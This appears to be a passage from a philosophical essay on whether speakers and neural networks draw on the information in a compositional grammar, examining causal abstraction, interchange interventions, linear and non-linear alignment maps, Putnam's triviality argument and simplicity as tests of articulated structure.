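The equivalence is plausible for ordinary speakers. In Evans's example, the speaker reacts to "Fa" by judging that the sentence is true if and only if John is bald. To make that judgement, a speaker must be able to think about John and have some grasp of predication. The description of what she does therefore already includes most of the connections that Peacocke requires. If a single state helps to produce ten such judgements, and altering it would make all ten be about Harry, little more is needed to conclude that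 the state carries the information that "a" denotes John.

The clerk is a harder case. She has the common factors, but whether she meets Davies's conditions depends on how one reads his requirement of semantic description. If her responses have to mean something to her, she fails, because she only puts cards in trays. If an observer can assign the meanings to the trays, she passes, and the two accounts differ on her case. The accounts are therefore equivalent only if the inputs and outputs have meaning in the first, stricter sense. A researcher who finds a common factor in an unfamiliar system can't use the equivalence to avoid asking about Peacocke's connections, because the same question would come up in working out what the system's inputs and outputs mean.

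### Does drawing on information require an inner language?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the language of thought hypothesis, according to which thinking consists of operations on inner symbols that combine much as words combine into sentences. On this view, someone who thinks that John is bald has an inner sentence with one part for John and another for baldness. Peacocke held that a mechanism can draw on information without any such language. In 2016 the philosopher Víctor Verdejo objected that information cannot cause anything unless some physical state is correlated with it.

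The objection has force because the Informational Criterion is a claim about explanation. Information is abstract and cannot cause anything, so when a speaker hears "Fa" and comes to think about John, physical events in her must cause the thought. The information that "a" denotes John can help explain the thought only through something physical. And once there is a physical state for each piece of information, and these states interact in ways that suit what they are about, a defender of inner language will say that the speaker has an inner language.

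A causal common factor supplies the physical state that Verdejo asks for. Peacocke can therefore agree that information needs a physical correlate and point to the single state behind the articulated speaker's reactions to sentences with "a". He can still deny that the correlate has to be an inner sentence.

Pereplyotchik's distinction between representing a rule and embodying it, which he develops from work by Edward Stabler and Devitt, supports him here. An ordinary personal computer stores its program in memory as a series of instructions, which it reads and carries out. A simple calculator may have no stored program. One part of its circuit might increase any number by one, taking "7 + 1" to 8 and "8 + 1" to 9. That part is a common cause of all such results, but the calculator contains no instruction to add one. In the terms Pereplyotchik adopts, the calculator embodies the rule without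 representing it. He equates embodiment with what Davies called implicit knowledge of a rule.

Fodor would resist extending this to people. His example is a rule for recognizing words: if you find the sounds of "the", label them as the word "the". For Fodor, such a rule can be a representation of a procedure, an inner command rather than an inner assertion. Devitt replies that the system would still have to look up and read a stored command, and he sees no need for this step. Even if a computer model of a skill consists entirely of if-then rules, he argues, the organism it models may simply have learned to respond to the condition with the action. Peacocke's transition clause is compatible with Devitt's view, since it requires only a causal power. The axiom for "a" could likewise be real in a speaker who has no inner sentence meaning "'a' denotes John", provided that something in her has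 the right connections and brings John into the resulting thought whenever "a" occurs.

But embodied rules still have to operate on something. The calculator has no stored instruction for addition, but it needs some internal form for 7 and for 8. Pereplyotchik accepts embodied rules but also argues that listeners build inner representations of phrase structure. The words of a sentence arrive one after another, and words that belong together can be far apart. To connect *key* with *is* in "The key next to the cabinets is", a listener has to keep track of which noun is the subject while hearing another noun. If she does this with structures whose parts recur in other sentences, she has something close to an inner language for sentences, even if the rules that build the structures are not written in it.

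Davies's condition of syntactic structure suggests a similar conclusion. It requires the inputs that a mechanism treats alike to share a physical property. For written sentences containing "a", that property can be the shape of the letter. But the step that combines John with baldness takes place inside the speaker, and its inputs are inner states. If one mechanism treats all her states about John alike, those states must also share such a property, which a defender of the language of thought could reasonably call her inner word for John.

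How much this concedes to Verdejo depends on what counts as a word in an inner language. A written word is a separable piece of a sentence that can be cut out and pasted elsewhere. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, whom Pereplyotchik quotes, note that some artificial networks have states with syntactic structure although the constituents are not parts of the whole in any simple sense. If a shared property, such as a direction in a network's activity, is enough for a word, then Peacocke's mechanisms may well need an inner language, but in a much weaker sense than the name suggests. If words have to be separable pieces, Verdejo's premise that information needs a physical correlate does not establish that the mechanisms need an inner language.

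The premise is also too weak to determine when a mechanism draws on information. The clerk's habit for the letter "a" is a physical state that correlates with exactly the ten sentences about John. Devitt even grants that a calculator embodies arithmetical "information" (his quotation marks), because the rules that govern it reflect facts about numbers. Peacocke's account requires information in the literal sense, and a physical correlate embodies that only if it also has the connections that the clerk's habit lacks.

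## Causal abstraction: testing a network for a grammar's causal structure

To find out whether a network's internal causes carry the information in a grammar, we first need to know whether they are organised like the grammar. Evans had to infer this organisation in human speakers from how they learn and lose language, but in an artificial network researchers can record and change every activation. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when the effects of these changes show that a network has the causal structure of a simpler model.

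To find out whether an activation affects a network's output, researchers have to change it rather than just record it. In probing, researchers train a separate program to identify some property of the input, such as which name a sentence contains, from the network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that it plays any part in producing the output. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

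### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. A network fits this definition because its units' activations are variables, and the weighted sums and nonlinear functions that produce them are mechanisms.

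The articulated theory of Evans's language is not itself a causal model, because its derivations are logical steps. But one can build a model from it with four variables:

- *Sentence* has 100 values, "Fa" to "Oj".
- *Name* has ten values, *a* to *j*. Its mechanism picks out the second letter of the sentence.
- *Predicate* has ten values, *F* to *O*. Its mechanism picks out the first letter.
- *Meaning* has 100 values, one for each truth condition. Its mechanism finds the object that the name denotes and the property that the predicate stands for, and combines them.

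For the sentence "Fa", *Name* is *a*, *Predicate* is *F* and *Meaning* is "John is bald". The listiform theory's model has only *Sentence* and *Meaning*, linked by a list of 100 pairs.

An intervention changes a mechanism and lets the rest of the model run as usual. In the latest version of their paper (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value. If *Sentence* is "Fa" and someone fixes *Name* at *b*, *Predicate* remains *F* and *Meaning* becomes "Harry is bald". A soft intervention replaces the mechanism with a different one, such as one for *Meaning* on which "a" denotes Harry. An interventional, as they call it, builds the new mechanism from the old one. In their example, a variable that is true when a number exceeds 5 becomes true when the number does not. The same operation on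 *Meaning* produces Davies's community of speakers who use every sentence as a denial.

### When a model abstracts a network

Comparing the model with a network requires an alignment map. The map assigns each of the model's variables a group of units that doesn't overlap with any other variable's group, and matches the group's activations to the variable's values. Every value must correspond to some activations. The map may leave units out, and it need not cover activations that never occur.

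A small network for the language has ten name units, ten predicate units and 100 output units, one for each truth condition. The sentence "Fa" sets the name unit for "a" and the predicate unit for "F" to 1 and leaves the other eighteen input units at 0. Each name unit has connections of weight 1 to the ten outputs about the person it names, and each predicate unit has connections of weight 1 to the ten outputs about its property. When the input is "Fa", the output "John is bald" therefore receives 2, eighteen other outputs receive 1, and the remaining 81 receive 0. The network's answer is the output with the highest activation. The obvious alignment pairs *Name* with the ten name units, *Predicate* with the ten predicate units and *Meaning* with the outputs.

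The alignment does two jobs. It translates states of the network into states of the model (call this translation τ), and it translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model (call this ω). Let Run(net, x) be the state that the network reaches after an intervention x, and Run(model, ω(x)) the state that the model reaches after the corresponding intervention. The model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention x that has a translation,

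τ(Run(net, x)) = Run(model, ω(x)).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the model's terms gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then performing it on the model. For instance, if we give the network "Fa", switch off the name unit for "a" and switch on the one for "b", we can read "Harry is bald" from the outputs. If we give the model "Fa" and fix *Name* at *b*, the mechanism for *Meaning* also gives "Harry is bald".

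Giving the network a different sentence also counts as an intervention, so the condition includes behavioural conformity. It is stronger than behavioural conformity alone because it also covers interventions on what happens between input and output.

In practice, a researcher only has to choose the groups of units. Whatever activations the name group has on "Fa" then count as *a*, because that is the name in "Fa". If the group has the same activations on "Fb", they would have to count as both *a* and *b*, so the alignment fails. But the group may have different activations on "Fa" and "Ga", provided that both work as *a* in every intervention. The definition can therefore allow for the variation in Davies's coffee problem, where one word corresponds to different patterns in different phrases.

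### Swapping a name

Researchers usually test the condition with interchange interventions, also known as activation patching. Each one uses two inputs. The base is the sentence the network is processing, and the source is the sentence that supplies the replacement activations. With "Fa" as the base and "Gb" as the source, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the network on "Gb" and record the activations of the name units. The one for "b" is at 1 and the other nine are at 0.
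2. Run the network on "Fa", but replace the activations of its name units with the recorded ones.
3. Let the rest of the network run. The output "Harry is bald" now receives 1 from the unit for "b" and 1 from the unit for "F", while no other output receives more than 1.
4. Compare this answer with the model's. When *Sentence* is "Fa" and *Name* is *b*, *Meaning* has the value that belongs to "Fb", which is "Harry is bald".

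The two agree, although the network received neither "Fb" nor its truth condition during the experiment.

With 100 possible bases and 100 possible sources, there are 10,000 swaps of this kind. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps after which the network's output matches the model's. The small network scores 100%, because its name part and its predicate part each work the same way whatever the other does.

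Suppose instead that the swapped units have no effect on the output. The network then always gives the truth condition of the base, which is correct whenever the source contains the same name. Each of the 100 bases shares its name with ten sources (counting itself), so 1,000 swaps are correct and the score is 10%.

A network with one unit for each sentence would also score 10%, but for a different reason. Swapping its sentence units replaces the whole sentence, so after the swap from "Gb" it answers "Harry is happy". That answer is correct only when base and source share a predicate, which again happens in 1,000 cases. For this language, one should expect a score of 10% from a network with no separate state for the name, so neither network should be counted as one-tenth articulated.

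Swapping names tests only one of the model's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines the accuracy separately for each variable, and requires a perfect score on all of them before concluding that every intervention has the same effect in both systems. Testing *Predicate* requires another 10,000 swaps. Replacing both parts at once, with the name from one source and the predicate from another, gives a million combinations. These double swaps can expose a side route that carries the sentence directly to the output. Such a route might interfere only when both the name and the predicate differ from those in the base, which no single swap can bring about.

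A language the size of English has too many combinations to try them all, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) estimates the score from a random sample of swaps. If 1,000 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, one can be 95% confident that the score for the whole set is above 99.7%. This holds only for the set the researcher sampled from.

### What a score below 100% means

A network could be like the speaker who learned "Fa" to "Fj" by heart and worked out the other ninety sentences from their words. Its name units would be active for every sentence but wouldn't affect the output for the ten memorized ones. If the base is one of the ninety, all 100 sources give the right result, which makes 9,000 correct swaps. If the base is one of the ten, only the ten sources with the same name do, which adds 100 correct swaps and makes the score 9,100 out of 10,000, or 91%.

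Another network might use its name units for every sentence but fail on a random nine swaps in 100. It would also score 91%, although its causal structure is quite different. The two networks can be distinguished by which swaps fail, since all 900 failures of the partly memorized network involve a base containing "F".

The score also depends on which swaps the researcher chooses. The same partly memorized network scores 10% on bases containing "F" and 100% on all the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make such choices explicit by defining approximate abstraction in terms of a measure of how similar two results are, a probability for each intervention and a way to summarise the results in one number. Interchange intervention accuracy counts each result as right or wrong and takes the average. Other researchers have proposed using the largest discrepancy instead, which would make sense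 if a single failure could be dangerous.

A score of 91% doesn't by itself mean that the articulated theory is 91% true of the network. The theory may be exactly right for some sentences and wrong for others, or roughly right for all of them. It may also be exactly right for all of them, but the researcher chose the wrong units.

One could also replace the model with one that fits the network perfectly. For the partly memorized network, that model would treat the ten sentences as idioms, and it would better describe what the network does. But if a network fails on a single odd case, adding an exception for that case does not obviously improve the model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, suggest that the simpler model may be more useful for predicting what the network will do next, even though it is strictly less accurate.

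A perfect score can also mislead if the test covers too few inputs. Suppose researchers use only the ten sentences "Fa", "Gb" and so on up to "Oj", and the network responds only to the predicate letter. It outputs "John is bald" for anything containing "F" and "Harry is happy" for anything containing "G". Among these ten sentences "F" occurs only with "a", so the researchers could mistake the state for "F" for a state for "a". All 100 swaps would then fit a model in which the name alone determines the truth condition. The new sentence "Fb" would reveal the error, since the model predicts "Harry is happy" and the network outputs "John is bald". A LessWrong post, *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, uses a similar case to argue that satisfying the formal condition on a restricted set of inputs is not enough. A model that is correct only for those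 inputs is not very helpful, since researchers look inside a network partly to predict what it will do with others.

### Directions instead of units

Trained networks rarely have a separate group of units for each variable. Suppose a network for Evans's language has only two units between input and output. We number the names and the predicates separately from 1 to 10, so that "a" and "F" are both 1, and "b" and "G" are both 2. One unit's activation is the sum of the name's number and the predicate's, and the other's is the name's number minus the predicate's. "Fa" gives the activations (2, 0), and "Gb" gives (4, 0).

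Swapping the sum unit from "Gb" into "Fa" produces (4, 0), which is the pattern for "Gb", so the network outputs "Harry is happy" instead of "Harry is bald". Swapping the other unit changes nothing. Neither unit stands for the name, and swapping both replaces the whole sentence.

Yet the network does keep the name and the predicate apart. If one adds the two activations, the result is always twice the name's number, and if one subtracts the second from the first, it is always twice the predicate's. For "Fa" these results are 2 and 2, and for "Gb" they are 4 and 4. One can therefore take 4 for the name from the source, keep 2 for the predicate from the base, and work out which activations would produce these results. The answer is (3, 1), the pattern for "Fb". This is a distributed interchange intervention, which swaps a direction in the network's activity instead of a unit. Grant, Han and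 colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the operation in a form equivalent to

new = W⁻¹[(I − D)·W·base + D·W·source].

Here "base" and "source" are the two lists of activations. The matrix W rewrites a list along new axes, which in the example are the sum and the difference. The matrix D picks out the axes that belong to the name, and I − D picks out the rest. W⁻¹ converts the mixture back into ordinary activations.

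A variable may need several directions, which together form a linear subspace. The ten names lie along a single direction in this example, but in another network they might need as many as nine. In a real network, nobody knows the right directions beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for learning them. The network and the high-level model stay fixed. A computer performs swaps along an initial set of axes, measures how far the outputs are from the high-level model's predictions, rotates the axes slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The researcher chooses the number of directions by hand, but a later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that too.

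Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. *AA* and *BB* do, because the objects match in both pairs, and so do *AB* and *CD*, because the objects differ in both pairs. *AB* and *CC* do not. The natural model of this task compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. The best score was 73% when the researchers aligned the two within-pair comparisons with groups of individual units, and 100% when they used learned directions instead.

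A rival model solves the task equally well, but its only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, and it computes everything else in the last step. It never scored above 55%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores come from the same swaps that the search used to find the directions, so the rival's failure is stronger evidence than the winner's success. Quine's problem was that two systems of rules may agree on every sentence. Here, interventions distinguished two models that agreed on every input.

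Swaps can also create states that the network would never reach on its own. In the two-unit network, swapping only the sum unit from "Fb" into "Fa" gives (3, 0), which would correspond to name 1.5 and predicate 1.5. What the network does from that state is little evidence of how it handles sentences. Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three common methods and found that the alterations often moved the network outside its normal range. They consider this harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network. It is dangerous if the unnatural state activates a normally dormant pathway that happens to produce the predicted output, because researchers would then count a success that has nothing to do with how the network ordinarily works.

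Learned directions also make the test more permissive, since a search can find relations that nobody would have thought to look for. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, as in the cases discussed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a perfect score is almost no evidence that the network shares the grammar's causal structure.

### Testing a variable and testing an axiom

A swap makes the network process "Fa" as if it contained "b", but it doesn't change what "a" denotes. In the high-level model, the axiom that "a" denotes John is part of the mechanism for *Meaning*, which turns the value *a* into a truth condition about John. The axiom is not a value of any variable. In the small network with twenty word units, the corresponding part is the ten connections from the name unit for "a" to the outputs about John.

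Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this difference with a circuit containing a gate that outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ. An experimenter can hold the gate's output at 1, so that the inputs no longer affect it. She can instead replace the gate with one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so that the output still depends on the inputs, but in a different way. An interchange intervention is a change of the first type, while changing an axiom is of the second.

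The states that Evans ascribed to speakers persist when nobody is talking. A network's weights also persist when it isn't running, but its activations don't. The state that makes "a" contribute John to ten different judgements is therefore more like a set of weights than an activation.

Passing all 10,000 swaps shows that every combination of a name state and a predicate state leads to the right truth condition. But the mechanism could achieve this with 100 separate arrangements, one for each combination. The small network can be compared with a version that has ten additional units, one for each person. In this version, the name unit for "a" connects only to the unit for John, which connects to the ten outputs about him. Both networks score 100% on every swap of names or predicates.

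To make "a" denote Harry in the version with person units, one can move the single connection from John's unit to Harry's, and all ten sentences containing "a" change together. In the original network, moving one connection changes only one sentence, so "Fa" comes to be about Harry while "Ga" is still about John. Revising the axiom there takes ten such moves. Davies's evidence from revision therefore distinguishes two networks that interchange interventions cannot tell apart. But the ten connections also form a single row in the network's table of weights, so how strongly the evidence distinguishes the networks depends on what counts as one change, as it did for Schröder's proposal.

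A careful test would have to exclude the simpler explanation that ten sentences are now about Harry because the letter "a" has been connected to the name unit for "b". The network would then process "a" as "b", but the denotation of "a" would stay the same. One can distinguish this from a changed axiom by recording the name state for "a" before making any change and inserting it into "Fc" afterwards. The recorded state will yield "Harry is bald" if the axiom has changed, but still "John is bald" if only the letter's connection has changed. In a complete set of 10,000 swaps with states recorded in advance, changing the axiom should alter the results of exactly the 1,000 swaps whose source contains "a".

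The commuting condition can cover this experiment too, if x is the change in weights and ω(x) is the change of axiom. But constructive abstraction, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it, uses only hard interventions, so a network can satisfy it even if no one has tested an axiom.

Two recent papers on other problems show that the difference matters. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simple type of network, that swapping activations and removing a component by editing weights measure different quantities. It constructs cases in which a swap in any single component changes the result, although the network needs none of these components individually. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) makes a network smaller by replacing mechanisms inside it with simpler ones, and then uses interchange interventions to check the result. Testing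 an axiom requires the same steps of replacing a mechanism and then repeating the swaps.

### How a result is computed

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare their project to work at Marr's second level. A high-level model can therefore be more specific than a statement at level 1.5. Such a statement covers both name-first and predicate-first algorithms, while a model with enough intermediate steps fits only one of them.

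Suppose a network works name-first. On "Fa" it forms a shortlist of the ten truth conditions about John and then uses the predicate to select one of them. A researcher who expects a predicate-first algorithm also looks for a shortlist, but one that contains the ten truth conditions about baldness. She finds the network's shortlist and swaps it from "Gb" into "Fa". Her model predicts "John is happy", because the source should supply the property and the base the person. The network answers "Harry is bald". The prediction and the answer agree only when base and source are the same sentence, so her score is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Yet the network draws on exactly the information that she supposed. (She could rescue her model by aligning its shortlist with the network's predicate units instead, since both have one state for each predicate, but that would leave her with no evidence of a predicate-first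 shortlist.)

She could also remove the shortlist from her model and connect the shortlist's causes directly to *Meaning*, an operation that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call marginalization. This leaves the model with *Sentence*, *Name*, *Predicate* and *Meaning*, which fits both name-first and predicate-first networks. Similarly, in the experiment on pairs of objects, a model that included only the comparison of the first pair scored up to 99%. It was a less detailed version of the model with both comparisons, not a rival to it.

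If she also removes *Name* and *Predicate*, only the pairing of sentences with truth conditions is left, and even a network that had memorized all 100 would fit it. The four-variable model is therefore the closest of the three to level 1.5. But it still describes only which states depend on which, and the researcher chose the labels *a* and *b* for its values. Peacocke's explanation also requires that the state labelled *a* supplies the information that the name denotes John.

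## How freely the grammar may be mapped onto the network

The researcher chooses the alignment map, which determines which part of the network's state counts as the name. If any map is allowed, even a network that has memorized whole sentences gets a perfect score against the articulated theory.

### A look-up table that passes

One possible network has 100 units between input and output, one for each sentence of Evans's language. The sentence "Fa" sets its own unit to 1 and leaves the other 99 at 0. Each unit has one connection, of weight 1, to the output for its truth condition. The network is a look-up table, and it has the causal structure of the listiform theory.

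The researcher now renames the table's states. She calls the state in which only the unit for "Fa" is active (*a*, *F*), the one for "Gb" (*b*, *G*), and so on. No two states get the same pair, so she can always translate back. To put the name from "Gb" into "Fa", she proceeds as follows:

1. Rename the base as (*a*, *F*) and the source as (*b*, *G*).
2. Replace *a* with *b* in the base, which gives (*b*, *F*).
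3. Translate back. The pair (*b*, *F*) belongs to the state in which only the unit for "Fb" is active.
4. Let the rest of the network run. It outputs "Harry is bald".

The articulated theory predicts this. The other 9,999 swaps of names work the same way, as do all swaps of predicates and all double swaps. The table scores 100% on everything, although no part of it helps to produce more than one answer.

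The renaming covers only 100 states, but one can extend it to a one-to-one map of all the infinitely many combinations of activations that 100 units can have. This map can even be smooth, so banning maps with sudden jumps would not exclude it.

The swap reached the unit for "Fb" only because the researcher had built into the map that "Fb" shares its name with "Gb" and its predicate with "Fa". She could instead arrange the 100 sentences at random in a ten-by-ten grid and write a high-level model whose two variables are the row and the column, and whose last mechanism lists the truth condition for each cell. The look-up table scores 100% against this model too. Unrestricted maps therefore put look-up tables in the same class as articulated speakers, whereas Schröder's complaint about Davies's criterion was that it put distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables.

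### The same table under linear maps

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums of activations. An obvious linear way to look for names in the table is to average the activations of the ten units whose sentences share a name. On "Fa", the average for *a* is 0.1 and the other nine averages are 0. The name part of this state is therefore 0.1 on each of the ten units for sentences containing "a".

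To swap in the name from "Gb", the researcher subtracts this part and adds 0.1 to each of the ten units for sentences containing "b". The unit for "Fa" is now at 0.9 and the unit for "Fb", which should be the highest, is at 0.1, so the network still outputs "John is bald". Its output is correct only when the base and source share a name, so the score is again 10%.

No linear split can produce the right states exactly, though another might do better than this one. After a swap, the state is the source's name part plus what remains of the base's state once its own name part is removed. If the result is always the state of the recombined sentence, all sentences containing "b" must supply the same name part, and all sentences containing "F" must leave the same remainder. Each of the 100 states would then be the sum of one of ten name vectors and one of ten predicate vectors, so together the states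 would span at most twenty dimensions. But the table's 100 states span 100 dimensions, because each has a different unit active.

Four sentences are enough to show the contradiction. If every state were such a sum, then

state(Fa) + state(Gb) = state(Fb) + state(Ga),

because both sides contain the same two names and the same two predicates. In the table, the left side has the units for "Fa" and "Gb" active and the right side has the other two. In the two-unit network that stores a sum and a difference, the equation holds: (2, 0) + (4, 0) and (3, 1) + (3, −1) both give (6, 0).

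This proof is about states, however, and interchange intervention accuracy counts outputs. A wrong state can still lead to the right answer. For rotations, which turn the axes without stretching them, one can also put a limit on the score. Let P extract the name part of a state, so that a swap turns the base into base + P(source − base). Consider the four swaps among "Fa", "Fb", "Ga" and "Gb" in which base and source share no letter. In each, a right answer requires the unit for the recombined sentence to end up higher than the unit for the source. Adding up these four requirements gives

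x · Px < 0,

where x has 1 for "Fa" and "Fb", −1 for "Ga" and "Gb", and 0 elsewhere. (The dot means multiplying unit by unit and adding the products.) But under a rotation x · Px is the squared length of Px, which cannot be negative. At least one of the four swaps must therefore fail. The language has 2,025 such groups of four, so no rotation can raise the table's score above 79.75%. Linear maps that stretch the axes escape this argument, because for them x · Px can be negative.

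### The non-linear representation dilemma

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm and any network, some one-to-one map aligns the two, so the table is not a special case. The proof relies mainly on two of the assumptions, that different inputs lead to different states at every layer and that every layer has at least one state that leads to each output. The other three are that one could list the possible inputs, that the network has enough units in a suitable order to match the algorithm's variables, and that the network gets the task right.

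A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the paper also tested whether such maps can be learned. It compared groups of individual units, rotations, and non-linear maps, which were themselves reversible neural networks. One task was again to compare two pairs of objects. With rotations, the model with both within-pair comparisons scored substantially lower in the network's third layer. With non-linear maps, it scored close to perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network keeps the two comparisons. The most complex map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

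The other task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the right continuation is "Juana". The high-level algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the giver is the person mentioned first or second. Only the two largest models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. The non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. Rotations followed the model's performance more closely and neared a perfect score only at the end of training.

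A model with random weights has no method for working out who received the mango, but its activations still differ from prompt to prompt, and a powerful enough map can learn to solve the task from those differences. The high score then reflects what the map has learned. In a further experiment, the score was low when the test prompts contained names that were not in the map's training data.

A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in some other way, but if she allows every map, she will find whatever she looks for. She could compromise by accepting a more complicated map only if it raises the score enough, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much improvement justifies the added complexity. The formal theory does not settle this because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out, putting a one-to-one translation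 in front of an exact causal abstraction produces another exact abstraction.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so we can call all the states it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and the rest "B". Under these names, the rock runs through ABABABA.

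Chalmers replies that a system implements an automaton only if it follows the automaton's rules in its actual run and would also have followed them if it had been in a different state or received a different input. Putnam's names don't guarantee the second condition.

This excludes the rock but not the look-up table, which gives the right response to every sentence and every swap. Chalmers himself found a similar gap. Suppose a system produces the right outputs, keeps a record of all its inputs, and has a dial that stays wherever one sets it. For any automaton with the same outputs, one can relabel each record as the state that the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The system therefore implements all such automata, including one that carries out a long calculation and ignores the result. Chalmers had to add the record to his system, but in the theorem about neural networks,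 the assumption that different inputs lead to different states at every layer already provides one.

His solution was to describe computations by states with several parts, and to require that each part correspond to its own physical region. He points out that if an "arbitrary global mapping" could fix the value of each part, the system would no longer have to work by the interaction of independent components. In the renamed table, for example, the value *b* has no place of its own, since a different unit is active in each of the ten sentences containing "b".

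But the requirement of separate regions also excludes the network that stores a sum and a difference, because its name and predicate occupy the same two units. Chalmers suspected that the requirement was too strong, since a computer with virtual memory still computes even though it can keep one item in different places at different times. He left open what a weaker condition of independence would be. He also suggested, but did not work out, a "uniformity" clause requiring one causal mechanism to underlie each formal transition, instead of a separate mechanism for each case. This clause is close to Davies's causal common factor.

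### Accepting the result

Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the theorem about neural networks as a stronger version of Putnam's triviality argument, and they largely accept it. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. If the class includes every map, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm. They do not find this absurd, because a researcher can use each map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. Even with the renamed table, she can change the name without changing the predicate.

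Their example of what may still seem wrong is a circuit that does the task with two pairs. The circuit compares the objects in the first pair but computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, so no component holds the result for the second pair. A map can still recover that result, because the second pair matches exactly when the first result and the final answer agree. But making the circuit behave as if the first pair did not match requires fixing the value of one component and rewiring another to ignore the first pair. Many people would deny that this circuit carries out the usual algorithm.

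Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute this reluctance to ideas about good explanation. An implementation claim can be true but explain little. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after it has learned more, and a contrived map is unlikely to help. The maps to permit may therefore depend on the system, the task and the purpose of the explanation.

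That is a reasonable view of explanation, but it doesn't give Peacocke what he needs. Whether a speaker understands "Fa" by drawing on the information that "a" denotes John is meant to be a fact about her, so it should not change when a psychologist becomes interested in a different prediction. A limit on maps that is suitable for level 1.5 has to come from how the mechanism works.

### Is linearity a principled limit?

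The best argument for linearity is that each unit responds to a weighted sum of the activations below it, so it can pick up, in one step, information that lies along a direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) suggests another argument. It proves, for networks with two common types of unit, that a linear map connects any two minimal networks that solve the same hard task. One could therefore build a minimal network from the grammar and test whether a linear map connects it with the trained one. But the theorem applies only to minimal networks, and trained networks are rarely minimal.

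Linear maps can also miss a variable that the network uses. Suppose names and predicates are each numbered from 1 to 10, and a single unit's activation is 100 times the predicate's number plus the name's number. "Fa" gives 101, "Gb" gives 202 and "Fb" gives 102. A linear map can only rescale one unit, so it cannot separate the name from the predicate. A non-linear map can separate the last two digits, which encode the name, and exchanging them between two sentences' activations gets every swap right.

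Whether that map has found anything depends on the rest of the network. In one version, the next layers isolate the last two digits, and a single unit for John responds to 01 whatever digits come before it. In another, the next layer has 100 units, one for each possible number, and each leads to its own truth condition. Both score 100% with the map that exchanges digits, but the second is the look-up table again. A researcher who allows only rotations can still tell them apart by testing every layer. She will find the name one step later in the first version but only the table in the second, on which no rotation scores above 79.75%.

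Researchers using linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit with no outgoing connections to a language model. The unit is at −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. Suppose another unit controls the verb, with negative values leading to *is* and positive values to *are*, and that it is at −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". If a researcher replaces the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the two units' axes with that of "the woman", the state moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the model continues with *are*. Gender then seems to control the verb's number, although the gender unit has no effect on the verb.

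Sutter and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can create such "parasite features" whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions. In Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment in two dimensions made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. Using the same type of map, they also found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that indicates whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. An established benchmark had treated this variable as a plausible part of the computation. But deleting the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions.

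### Simplicity and new inputs

A preference for simple descriptions works well for the first look-up table, as long as we count the map along with the theory. The listiform theory needs 100 axioms and hardly any map. The articulated theory needs 21 axioms, but its map has to assign a pair to each of the 100 units, for a total of 121 entries. For the network with twenty word units, the articulated theory and its map need only 41 entries, so the articulated description is simpler.

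Davies's memory matrix reverses this result. It also stores a list, but in a grid, so the map needs only two instructions, one for reading off the row (the predicate) and one for the column (the name). The articulated description now has 23 entries and is simpler than the listiform one, although the speaker's understanding still comes from 100 stored sentences. Simplicity measures how neatly the states are arranged, which may make no difference to how the mechanism uses them.

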